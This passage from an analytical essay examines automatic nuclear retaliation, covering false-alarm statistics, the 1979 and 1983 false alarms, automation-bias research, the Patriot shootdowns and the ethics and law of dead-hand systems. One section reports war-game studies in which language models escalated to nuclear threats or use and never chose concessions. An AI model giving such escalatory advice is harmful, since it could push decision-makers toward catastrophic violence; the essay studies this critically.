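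The table shows what happens as the false-alarm rate falls. It uses the earlier launch thresholds for a vulnerable state (56%) and a secure one (91%), which assume that launching on a false alarm is as bad as losing the ability to retaliate.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true | Vulnerable state | Secure state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% | Waits | Waits |
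| 1 in 5,000 | 99 | 20 | 83% | Launches | Waits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 1 | 99% | Launches | Launches |

With the worst sensors, neither state launches on an alarm alone, so none of the 999 false alarms starts a war. With sensors that raise a false alarm once in 5,000 occasions, the vulnerable state launches on every alarm, including 20 false ones. Better sensors have made it more dangerous, because its leaders now have good reason to believe an alarm. Mistaken launches become less frequent again only when sensors are much more accurate. But if a mistaken launch is five times as bad as losing the ability to retaliate, the vulnerable state launches only when an alarm is at least 86% likely to be real, so it also waits at 83%.

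How believable an alarm seems also depends on how likely leaders thought an attack was beforehand. If they put the chance at 1 in 50 during a crisis, an alarm from even the worst sensors looks 67% likely to be true, which is enough for the vulnerable state to launch. Software can also raise that first estimate. The Soviet computer model VRYAN may have done this in the early 1980s by tracking how far the balance of power had shifted against Moscow.

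A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Requiring two such sensors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, to agree raises the chance that an alarm is true from 9% to about 91%. But if a shared fault sets off both once in every 1,000 occasions, the chance drops to 47%.

### What the error rates leave out

Nobody knows these rates very well. Each day of peace gives engineers more evidence of how often their sensors raise false alarms, but no warning system has faced a real nuclear missile attack. Software trained on simulated attacks may learn quirks of the simulation that a real attack would not share. The peacetime false-alarm rate may also not hold in a war, when sensor data are least reliable.

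The calculation also assumes that false alarms happen at random, but Horowitz notes that an adversary or a third party could cause one deliberately. Someone who wanted to provoke a launch would choose a moment when leaders already expected an attack. An attacker might instead try to suppress a real alarm. With the worst sensors in the example, the chance that an attack is under way when no alarm sounds is only about 1 in 99,000, so officers would see little reason to look further.

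Ordinary software faults can appear in conditions that nobody thought to test. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 a fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Very thorough testing can remove nearly all such faults from a small program. Teams of NASA engineers did this for the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines of code, but the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million.

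Faults do more damage in a tightly coupled system, in which one step sets off the next with little time or opportunity for people to intervene. Suppose a false alarm automatically sends bombers into the air. The other side's sensors correctly detect the bombers, and its forces go on alert. The first side's sensors then correctly detect that alert, which looks like further evidence of an attack.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

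On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise, designed to look realistic, had got into the live warning system. Interceptor aircraft took off. But officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and within minutes they judged the alarm false. They could do this because they had access to the sensors' own data as well as the display. A system that merged all the data into a single estimate would have made the error harder to find.

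During the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, the officer on duty had less information. The new Oko satellite system reported five American missile launches, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. Petrov later said that the system reported the strike with the "highest" confidence. Horowitz and colleagues quote him as having "a funny feeling" in his gut. He put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. The usual explanation is that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

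Petrov's report was firmer than his own estimate justified. If he thought the odds were even, the accurate message was that he did not know, and his superiors might have found that much more alarming. If the attack had been real, the same decision would have been a disastrous false negative, so the case shows the value of human doubt only because the machine happened to be wrong. Petrov also said in interviews that a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. He was using knowledge of how wars start, which the satellite system lacked.

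Sources disagree about how close the world came to war. Horowitz writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. The evidence on Soviet procedure suggests that more would have had to go wrong, so Petrov may have spared Soviet leaders some frightening minutes without being the last barrier to war. Soviet forces reportedly waited for radar to confirm an attack, and there were no missiles for radar to track. Podvig's view is that leaders would also have waited for explosions, which would make war even less likely, but Surikov claims that they planned to pre-empt, which would make it more likely.

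### Trusting the machine too much

Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiment on how automation can mislead its users in the late 1990s. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Students with only the instruments did much better in these situations.

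The aid itself seems to cause the missed events. *Automation*, a study that tested people on identical events with and without an aid, found that the omissions did not come from general complacency, and that people with the aid did modestly better whenever it worked. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a test in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, although automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. A hospital would gladly accept those mistakes in return for the higher accuracy, but the trade is less attractive in nuclear warning, where the harm from a single mistake could outweigh all the ordinary improvements.

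Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and people could change their answers.

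People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful. But the percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure how often people relied on AI too much.

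Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In easier rounds where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested.

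The civilians may have had good reason to defer, since they got only 52% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. The gap in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but cadets differ from civilians in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that military training caused it. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because every participant who could change an answer had first received advice. Those errors matter to a government that worries most about missing an attack.

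### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, two of which hit these aircraft. In both cases people made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot force.

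According to Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*, the crews also expected heavy missile attacks in Iraq, which would have required the batteries to respond quickly and with a good deal of autonomy. But allied aircraft in the area far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. As in the alarm calculation, the rarer real missiles were, the more likely an apparent missile was to be something else.

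The shootdowns had causes beyond the crews' trust in the machine. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, uses the shootdowns to support a theory that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. On this view, operators needed a system whose errors were easier to notice, and telling them to be more sceptical would not have been enough.

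Hawley also concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. This weakens official promises to keep a human in the loop, which guarantee that someone must approve a launch but not that the person can judge whether the warning is true. Hawley reports in *Controlling Armed Robots* that, after 25 years of experience with Patriot, the Army was slowly moving away from using its fully automatic mode.

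### Pressure, shared duty and lost skill

Time pressure makes people more likely to accept the first plausible answer. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who contrasts quick, intuitive judgement with slower, deliberate reasoning. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

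People may also defer to a machine as they would to a superior. In a warning centre, this deference could grow as an alarm moves up the chain of command. Each officer who passes the alarm on gives it the authority of a higher rank, even if they all rely on the same screen and add no new evidence.

Reminding officers that they are responsible for their decisions may achieve little if they do not already feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots of highly automated aircraft feel accountable, and found that their attempts made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Pilots in the study also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared, which is a reason for some caution about recollections such as Petrov's.

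People often put in less effort when they share a task, and they may do the same when they share it with a machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report, and to follow its wrong instructions. Nuclear forces often require two people to act together. This is a good safeguard against one person acting without orders, but it may add little protection against a false alarm if both people are looking at the same display.

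People can also lose skills when a machine normally does the work for them. When Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, its pilots had manual control but misunderstood how the aircraft would respond, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Horowitz later cited the crash as an example of pilots trusting the autopilot over their own judgement. The earlier description fits better, because the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand in conditions they seldom faced. A warning officer could be in a similar position if software normally sorted the signals and failed only during an attack.

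None of these studies tested people on nuclear duty. The evidence on missed events, crews and accountability comes from flight simulators. The idea that deference grows as an alarm moves up the chain of command is an inference. Warning officers have more training than students in a simulator, and they know that a mistake could be catastrophic. But they wait for an event that almost never happens, and the simulator experiments suggest that people with automated aids do badly at this kind of monitoring.

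### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The aids in most of these experiments gave short, simple advice, but a large language model can write a persuasive argument for an attack. Researchers have therefore begun to test what these models recommend. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in war games and found that most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

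In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 simulated crises. The scenarios included a contest over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice in advance.

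At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude reached the level of using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and a rule that simulated accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme moves into it. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender, even when they were losing badly.

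GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is worrying for a state with very little warning time, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. Every game also produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory. The models acted as national leaders, whereas a model in a real command centre would more likely advise people who could reject its proposals.

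Jensen and colleagues tested advice more directly. They asked eight American and Chinese models what a particular state should do in each of 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, all written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation in a crisis, the choices were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and added sentences to some scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times on every model.

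The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers about escalation, but they proposed nuclear threats much more often. Threats and use together made up between 8% of answers, for Baidu's ERNIE, and 23%, for GLM, another Chinese model. Answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model proposes a nuclear option one time in five, an adviser who asks it three times has a 49% chance of getting at least one such proposal. An adviser who already favoured a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model proposed one.

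The recommendations also depended on which state was involved. In otherwise identical situations, the share of nuclear options, averaged across the models, was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. If the same pattern held in real use, two of the states that should be most tempted by automation under the hypothesis would also receive the most aggressive advice. Jensen and colleagues caution that the differences are not necessarily bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. For three of the models, adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear options by 4 to 8 percentage points.

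The questions were multiple-choice and in English, and there were no human answers for comparison. In a smaller check, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, often to combine options or attach conditions. The results apply only to the versions tested, and developers replace their models every few months. The results are good evidence that advice can vary with the model, the wording and chance, but weak evidence of what a military system with its own data and instructions would recommend.

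Researchers know much less about how such advice affects the people who receive it. Pogrebna and Paul, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Human Bias in Nuclear Decision Making*, describe a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The simulation was a prototype, so it is better suited to finding problems than to measuring how often they occur. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) argues that AI advice may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. One of the experiments on automation bias in *AI Nuclear Integration* used language models in place of human participants, which is an easy way to try out a questionnaire but cannot show how an officer would respond to a machine's advice.

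### Better machines, training and too little trust

Automation can also protect people from their own errors. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes in war. Faster detection could give leaders more time to check a warning. A well-designed system might have shown Petrov at once that reflected sunlight was a likely cause of the warning, given the satellite's viewing angle.

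But more reliable machines also give people less reason to check them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) likewise argues that experts verify less when they use highly accurate systems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine errs once in 1,000 cases and its operators catch 80% of the errors, so one case in 5,000 goes wrong. If engineers cut the machine's error rate to one in 5,000 but the operators then catch only 10% of the errors, about one case in 5,600 goes wrong, which is only slightly better even though the machine errs a fifth as often.

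In the study of two-person crews, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but did not change errors of omission. Such training might help officers question a false alarm without making them more likely to notice an attack that the system had missed. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* attributes the bias to the system's design and the organisation's habits as well as to the individual user. A government could, for instance, make sure that officers can see the raw sensor data, as American officers could in 1979, and reward those who report doubts.

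People can also make deadly mistakes by trusting automation too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Ding cites the same accident as a case of flawed software development. Both accounts could be right, since a crew may well reject correct information that a system presents badly. In the West Point experiment, when correct AI advice contradicted them, cadets and civilians alike rejected it about 45% of the time, far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

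Horowitz combines the two dangers in a model with three stages. When a technology is new, people expect too much of it and are prone to automation bias. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns when better rifles were available. With enough experience, people's expectations match the technology's performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. He thinks the risk to nuclear stability is greatest in the first stage, and that a little too much distrust might be a useful hedge in detecting missile attacks.

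He presents the model as a simplification, and it may fit nuclear warning less well than other technologies. To calibrate their trust in a machine, people must find out when it was right or wrong. Warning officers see many quiet days and a few false alarms, but never a real attack. Experience can therefore teach them to doubt alarms but not when to believe one, and a government whose greatest fear is missing an attack may not want officers biased towards doubt.

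## What is ethically at stake in automatic retaliation?

A government that sets up automatic retaliation arranges to kill millions of people, most of them civilians, possibly after it has itself ceased to exist. Cold War philosophers debated whether a state may threaten retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out, and what good retaliation does once deterrence has failed. Later writers on autonomous weapons asked who is responsible when a machine kills by mistake. Automatic retaliation also raises the question of what people lose if nobody can refuse to fire.

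### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It cannot safely bluff, because the enemy would probably find out through leaks or spies. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, delay the world's recovery and perhaps spread enough fallout to end the human race. Kavka calls this a "special deterrent situation", which has four conditions:

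1. To prevent a terrible and unjust attack, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it happens.
2. This intention would very likely deter the attack.
3. The retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
4. If the attack happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka adds the moral premise that when the stakes are enormous, people should do whatever has the best expected results. He limits this to preventing great harm and serious injustice, and to acts that carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. The last limit is meant to make the premise acceptable even to people who think deliberately killing the innocent is always wrong.

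Three paradoxes follow. The first is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This conflicts with the common belief that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. Kavka replies that most intentions matter because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention also affects what the enemy does. If it deters the attack, the wrongful retaliation never happens.

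The second paradox is that a rational and morally good leader could not form this intention, knowing there would be conclusive reasons not to act on it. The third is that such a leader should therefore try to become a worse person, for example through re-education that makes revenge seem more important than innocent lives.

Some philosophers reject the first step. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, Jeff McMahan rejects what he calls the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence, that the intention is wrong, although he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Claire Finkelstein writes that a commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation that would ordinarily be wrong to carry out.

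Writing about rationality and not morality, David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a retaliatory intention, it is also rational to act on it. Duncan MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) explains a difficulty with this. Before an attack it is advantageous to be disposed to retaliate, but afterwards it is advantageous to be disposed not to, so Gauthier's own principle seems to imply that the survivors should change their minds.

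Gauthier later gave up part of his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that a general policy of making threats can be worthwhile even though the few that fail must be carried out. But he made an exception for "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring disaster on the person who carried them out. If one failed, the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained, so a rational person could not sincerely make such a threat.

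David Lewis accepts that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he argues that forming the intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so people can judge them differently. But he thinks this paradox has little to do with real nuclear deterrence, because leaders who had suffered an attack could never be sure that retaliation was pointless.

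### Replacing the intention with a device

A machine that retaliates automatically spares leaders from having to corrupt themselves. MacIntosh shows why with a puzzle that Kavka invented. Someone is offered $1 million to intend tonight to drink a mildly poisonous liquid tomorrow, and will get the money even without drinking it. This intention is hard to form, because by tomorrow there will be no reason to drink. Most people could easily drink the poison immediately if the offer were for that instead. In the same way, a leader who could not sincerely intend to retaliate tomorrow could press a button today that guarantees retaliation.

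The device therefore avoids the second and third paradoxes, but a version of the first remains, because someone still chose to arrange the killing. MacIntosh compares building such a device to hiring a killer to do what one could not do oneself. He argues that nations with doomsday devices are responsible for what the devices do, because the retaliation is part of an action that began before the attack.

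Kavka's moral premise also gives less support to an automatic retaliation device than to a leader's intention to retaliate, because the leader can still change his mind. The premise allows only a small risk of doing something inherently evil, so a machine that nobody can stop stays within this limit only if a failure of deterrence and a mistaken launch are both very unlikely.

The legal philosopher Lawrence Alexander gives a more direct defence of automatic punishment in *The Doomsday Machine* (1980). He imagines a satellite that detects every crime and disintegrates anyone who commits one knowingly and without an excuse, even if the crime is only overparking. Nobody can stop it, even out of mercy. Alexander compares it to a castle moat that drowns a burglar who cannot swim and has been told about the moat. He argues that it is permissible for such devices to do harm out of all proportion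 to the offence if the victim has no right to do what triggers the harm and has had adequate notice of it.

Nuclear retaliation fails both conditions for most of the people it would kill. They would not have ordered the attack, and many would be children. A secret system would give them no notice, and a public one would warn people who could not stop their leaders. Alexander also assumes that his satellite never makes a mistake about guilt. At most, his argument could justify a device that reliably killed only the people who had launched the attack.

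### What good does retaliation do after an attack?

Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, sees little moral difference between the first attacker and the retaliator, since "two wrongs do not make a right". He also thinks retaliation would not be rational. Lewis agrees that a massive strike purely for revenge would be wrong, because it would mostly hit people who obeyed the enemy's rulers out of fear and whom he sees as victims of those rulers.

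But Lewis thinks a counterattack might still do some good by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired, persuading the enemy to stop, or preventing it from dominating the world after the war. Surrender might instead be the best way to save the country. Leaders would have to choose without knowing how much of their country was left, how large the explosions had been or which way the wind was blowing. Lewis concludes that it could be right to retaliate as a desperate gamble, and that leaders should intend to retaliate only if it would be right.

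This defence does not extend to a machine that retaliates whatever the circumstances. Lewis writes that officers who intended to fire whether or not it was right would be "a danger to mankind" and should lose their posts. A dead hand that needs no human decision would be built to do what he condemned in those officers.

Lewis also thought that the United States could deter its enemies without threatening useless revenge, because even a strike confined to the enemy's remaining weapons would be terrifying. A vulnerable state with a few surviving missiles could not make the same threat, because it would have little hope of disarming a much larger enemy. Its retaliation would be closer to pure revenge. The states with the most to gain from a dead hand would therefore find it hardest to justify using one.

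### Comparing the expected deaths

The best argument for automatic retaliation is that its certainty prevents wars, not that it does any good after one has started. Whether automatic retaliation saves lives depends on how many attacks it prevents and how often it launches by mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear attack would kill 50 million people and that retaliation would kill another 50 million. As in an earlier example, the state has a 21% chance of retaliating without a dead hand and a 63% chance with one. If the chance of an attack without the dead hand is 0.1% a year, the expected number of deaths per year is

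0.001 × (50 million + 0.21 × 50 million) = 60,500

A mistaken launch would kill 100 million people, because the enemy would retaliate in full. The table compares three possible effects on the yearly chance of attack.

| Effect of the dead hand on the chance of attack | Expected yearly deaths without it | With it, if it never fires by mistake | With it, if it has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of firing by mistake |
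|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.1% to 0.08% | 60,500 | 65,200 | 165,200 |
| Falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | 60,500 | 40,750 | 140,750 |
| Falls from 1% to 0.5% | 605,000 | 407,500 | 507,500 |

In the first row, the dead hand results in more deaths overall even if it never fires by mistake. It prevents a fifth of the attacks, but the remaining attacks are three times as likely to lead to retaliation. With these numbers, it would have to prevent more than about 26% of attacks to reduce deaths.

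In the second row, the dead hand prevents half of the attacks and saves almost 20,000 lives a year on average. A yearly chance above about 1 in 5,000 of launching by mistake would cancel this gain. In the third row, the state is ten times as likely to suffer an attack, so the gain is ten times as large. The dead hand would then save lives on balance even with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of launching by mistake.

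The last column shows only the extra risk of a mistaken launch. If a dead hand also kept leaders from launching on false alarms, as some of Perimeter's builders hoped, the extra risk would be smaller and might be negative. Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, and a government that wants a dead hand can easily choose values that support building one.

Adding up deaths also leaves out the difference, important to many people, between killing someone and failing to stop someone else from killing. A government is more directly responsible for the victims of its own mistaken launch than for those of an enemy's attack. On this view, a dead hand could still be wrong even if it saved slightly more people than it killed.

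### People who bear the risk without choosing it

A ruler who counted only his own citizens would reach a different result, because a machine can protect them while increasing total deaths. In the first row, their expected deaths from an attack fall from 50,000 to 40,000 a year, while expected deaths abroad rise from 10,500 to 25,200. But his citizens also bear the risk of a mistaken launch. If one led the enemy to kill 50 million of them, a 1 in 5,000 chance of it each year would cancel their gain.

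Automatic retaliation exposes citizens to a risk they have not agreed to take. All defence policies do this to some people, but elections give voters at least a little control over those policies. Autocracies offer no such control, and secrecy weakens it in democracies too. Soviet citizens did not know about Perimeter, and American voters in the 1950s did not know about Eisenhower's pre-delegation.

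A ruler may be wrong to claim that his people would accept the system if they understood how it protected them. His interests and theirs can differ, especially if the system responds to attacks on the leadership. Under North Korea's 2022 law, a conventional strike that endangered the nuclear command could lead to nuclear retaliation, and the enemy's response could kill a large part of the population. The threat of retaliation might save Kim Jong Un's life, but if he were killed, many North Koreans might reasonably prefer surviving to avenging him.

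People in other countries have even less say. South Koreans and Japanese live close to North Korea's targets or among them, and fallout can cross borders. They would bear part of the risk of a mistaken launch without any of the protection.

### Who would be responsible for a mistaken launch?

Suppose a fully automatic dead hand mistakes an earthquake for a nuclear attack during a crisis. The ruler switched it on but did not want it to fire without an attack. The designers may have warned that it could fail, or been unable to foresee this fault. The operators only kept it running. The machine cannot understand blame or suffer punishment.

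Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes serious harm but nobody seems to have had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He held that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so using weapons for which nobody could be responsible is wrong.

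Accountability is hardest to establish for software whose behaviour its own designers cannot predict or explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) describes a fictional war over Taiwan in which operators cannot tell whether their AI systems' actions were justified, and argues that this prevents meaningful accountability. A crude dead hand is easier to understand because its designers know which sensor and communication conditions will make it fire, and can foresee at least some of the ways those conditions could arise without an attack.

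The usual reply is that people who deploy a dangerous system are responsible for what it does, because they know it can make a mistake even if they do not know which one. Similarly, a driver who goes through a town at twice the speed limit is not excused because he did not know whom he might hit. MacIntosh's view of doomsday devices leads to the same conclusion. A system's unpredictability is a reason not to switch it on, so it adds to the ruler's responsibility.

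Designers who exaggerated the system's reliability would also deserve some of the blame, as would officers who ignored signs of a fault. In a regime that punishes people for bad news, an engineer who kept quiet would have a partial excuse, and more of the responsibility would fall on the ruler who made it dangerous to report problems.

This reply largely closes the gap in principle but may have little practical effect. After a nuclear war, the ruler might be dead and there might be no court to try anyone. Responsibility can prevent a mistaken launch only if people feel it beforehand, when they can still test the system, object to it or refuse to switch it on.

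Automation may weaken that feeling by putting moral distance between people and the deaths they help to cause. An engineer adjusts a sensor, a technician replaces a cable, and a ruler approves a plan for an event he expects never to happen. Missile crews are already too far away to see their victims. A dead hand adds months or years between the human decision and the killing, and makes the killing depend on a condition that may never be met.

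Johnson warns that using AI in strategic decisions could start a "slippery slope" towards abandoning human moral responsibility. He connects the risk that operators will defer to machines with research showing that people are prone to harm others when an authority figure orders them to. That research concerns human authority, so it is a prediction that nuclear officers would respond to machines in the same way. In his 2025 paper, Johnson recommends rules that spell out what each human operator is responsible for, and several human confirmations before any very high-stakes action.

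### The value of being able to refuse

Alexander imagines a castle owner who comes home to find the crocodiles in his moat attacking a trespasser who had fair warning. The owner could call them off with a whistle, and Alexander asks what he should do. If he must still use the whistle, Alexander writes, people have "a great incentive" to build machines they cannot stop.

If the owner of a guard dog throws away the whistle that calls it off, he can no longer be guilty of refusing to use it, but the trespasser's life is worth just as much as before. Making retaliation unstoppable is troubling in the same way, because a government avoids a terrible choice later by making it in advance, when it knows much less about the circumstances.

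If the alarm is false, an officer who refuses to fire prevents a nuclear war. If the attack is real but retaliation would achieve nothing, refusing spares millions of people in the other country. But an enemy who expects officers to refuse may be less afraid to attack in the first place.

Leaving the choice to a human may weaken deterrence only slightly, since most of a dead hand's deterrent benefit in the earlier example came from making retaliation possible, not from removing human choice. An enemy also could not count on a person refusing to launch. Kavka worried that spies would discover a bluff, but Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, did not know himself whether he would have launched, so spies could not have discovered it either.

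Human refusal is unreliable, however. Officers may obey when they should refuse, or refuse because of panic or a mistake. Lewis thought missile crews should normally follow a launch order, because their commander would probably know more than they did and crews could not coordinate otherwise. This argument is weaker for officers in a dead hand's bunker. Their commanders are silent, and they may have only sensor readings and instructions written before the war, so their own judgement matters more.

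Humans also kill wrongly. In the 1960s, for example, American officers following their instructions might have destroyed China in reply to a Soviet attack. A machine feels no anger, and engineers could limit its targets in advance. But a government could use software to limit what officers can fire and still let them refuse to fire at all, a safeguard that full automation removes.

A ruler who distrusts his officers may be glad to lose this safeguard. But a machine also lacks the empathy that Johnson thinks people need to recognise when an enemy is trying to end a conflict.

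### What international law requires

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice gave a non-binding advisory opinion on whether international law permits states to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the main conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court held that threatening or using these weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether doing so would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

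A state might use this uncertainty to defend a dead hand, since an attack that killed its government could well threaten its survival. But retaliation could not save a state that had already been destroyed, and if the alarm was false, there would have been no attack to defend against.

The Court also reasoned that threatening force is illegal in any case where using it would be illegal. On this reasoning, a government cannot defend an unlawful retaliation plan just by saying that it hopes never to carry it out. The Court's reasoning resembles the moral principle that Kavka's first paradox challenges.

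Any nuclear strike would also have to satisfy the ordinary rules on attacks. The rule of distinction allows armed forces to attack only military targets, never civilians as such. The rule of proportionality forbids them to attack even a military target if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A dead hand aimed at cities to kill their inhabitants would break the first rule. Because many civilians live near missile bases, a dead hand aimed at those bases could break the second rule even if it satisfied the first.

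Proportionality is particularly hard to automate, because someone has to judge the military advantage of a strike from the information available at the time. Striking a silo might prevent another attack if it still holds missiles, but would achieve very little if it is empty. Planners who chose the targets months earlier could not know which silos would still hold missiles, and a dead hand that detects only explosions and broken communication links could not detect this either. Soldiers also have a legal duty to disobey plainly criminal orders, but that duty cannot prevent a launch that needs no soldiers.

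## Would these states really discount the risks?

Moral objections to automatic retaliation, and evidence that people trust machines too much, can restrain a government only if its leaders take them seriously. In the third part of the hypothesis, Johnson claims that insecure, undemocratic states with centralised command, whose legitimacy rests on official narratives, would probably be "less concerned about the potential risks" of automation than other states, and least concerned about the ethical and cognitive risks.

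The claim is only that these states worry less than others, so they could still worry a good deal. It also combines several conditions, and it is unclear which of them makes leaders less concerned. Johnson offers little direct evidence for it. He notes that much of China's work on AI serves surveillance and social stability, even though Chinese officials support regulating military AI. This indicates what the Communist Party wants from AI at home, but not how it weighs the chance of an accidental nuclear war. One of Johnson's own sources, a 2019 article in the Chinese army's newspaper, calls for international rules on military AI.

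### Three meanings of "discount"

A government might discount a risk because it does not know about it or does not much care. It might also accept a risk it takes seriously because it fears something else more. Ignorance and indifference are failings of judgement, but this last choice can be sound reasoning by a government in a bad position.

All three can lead to the same decision. Suppose a government builds a dead hand if the security it expects to gain exceeds the expected harm from a mistaken launch. The numbers in the table are invented. The true chance of a mistaken launch is 1% a year, and a government that cares properly about the harm rates that harm at 100.

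| Government | Chance of a mistaken launch, as leaders see it | Harm, as leaders rate it | Expected harm | Expected gain | Builds it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and careful | 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Unaware | 0.2% | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Indifferent | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Insecure and careful | 1% | 100 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

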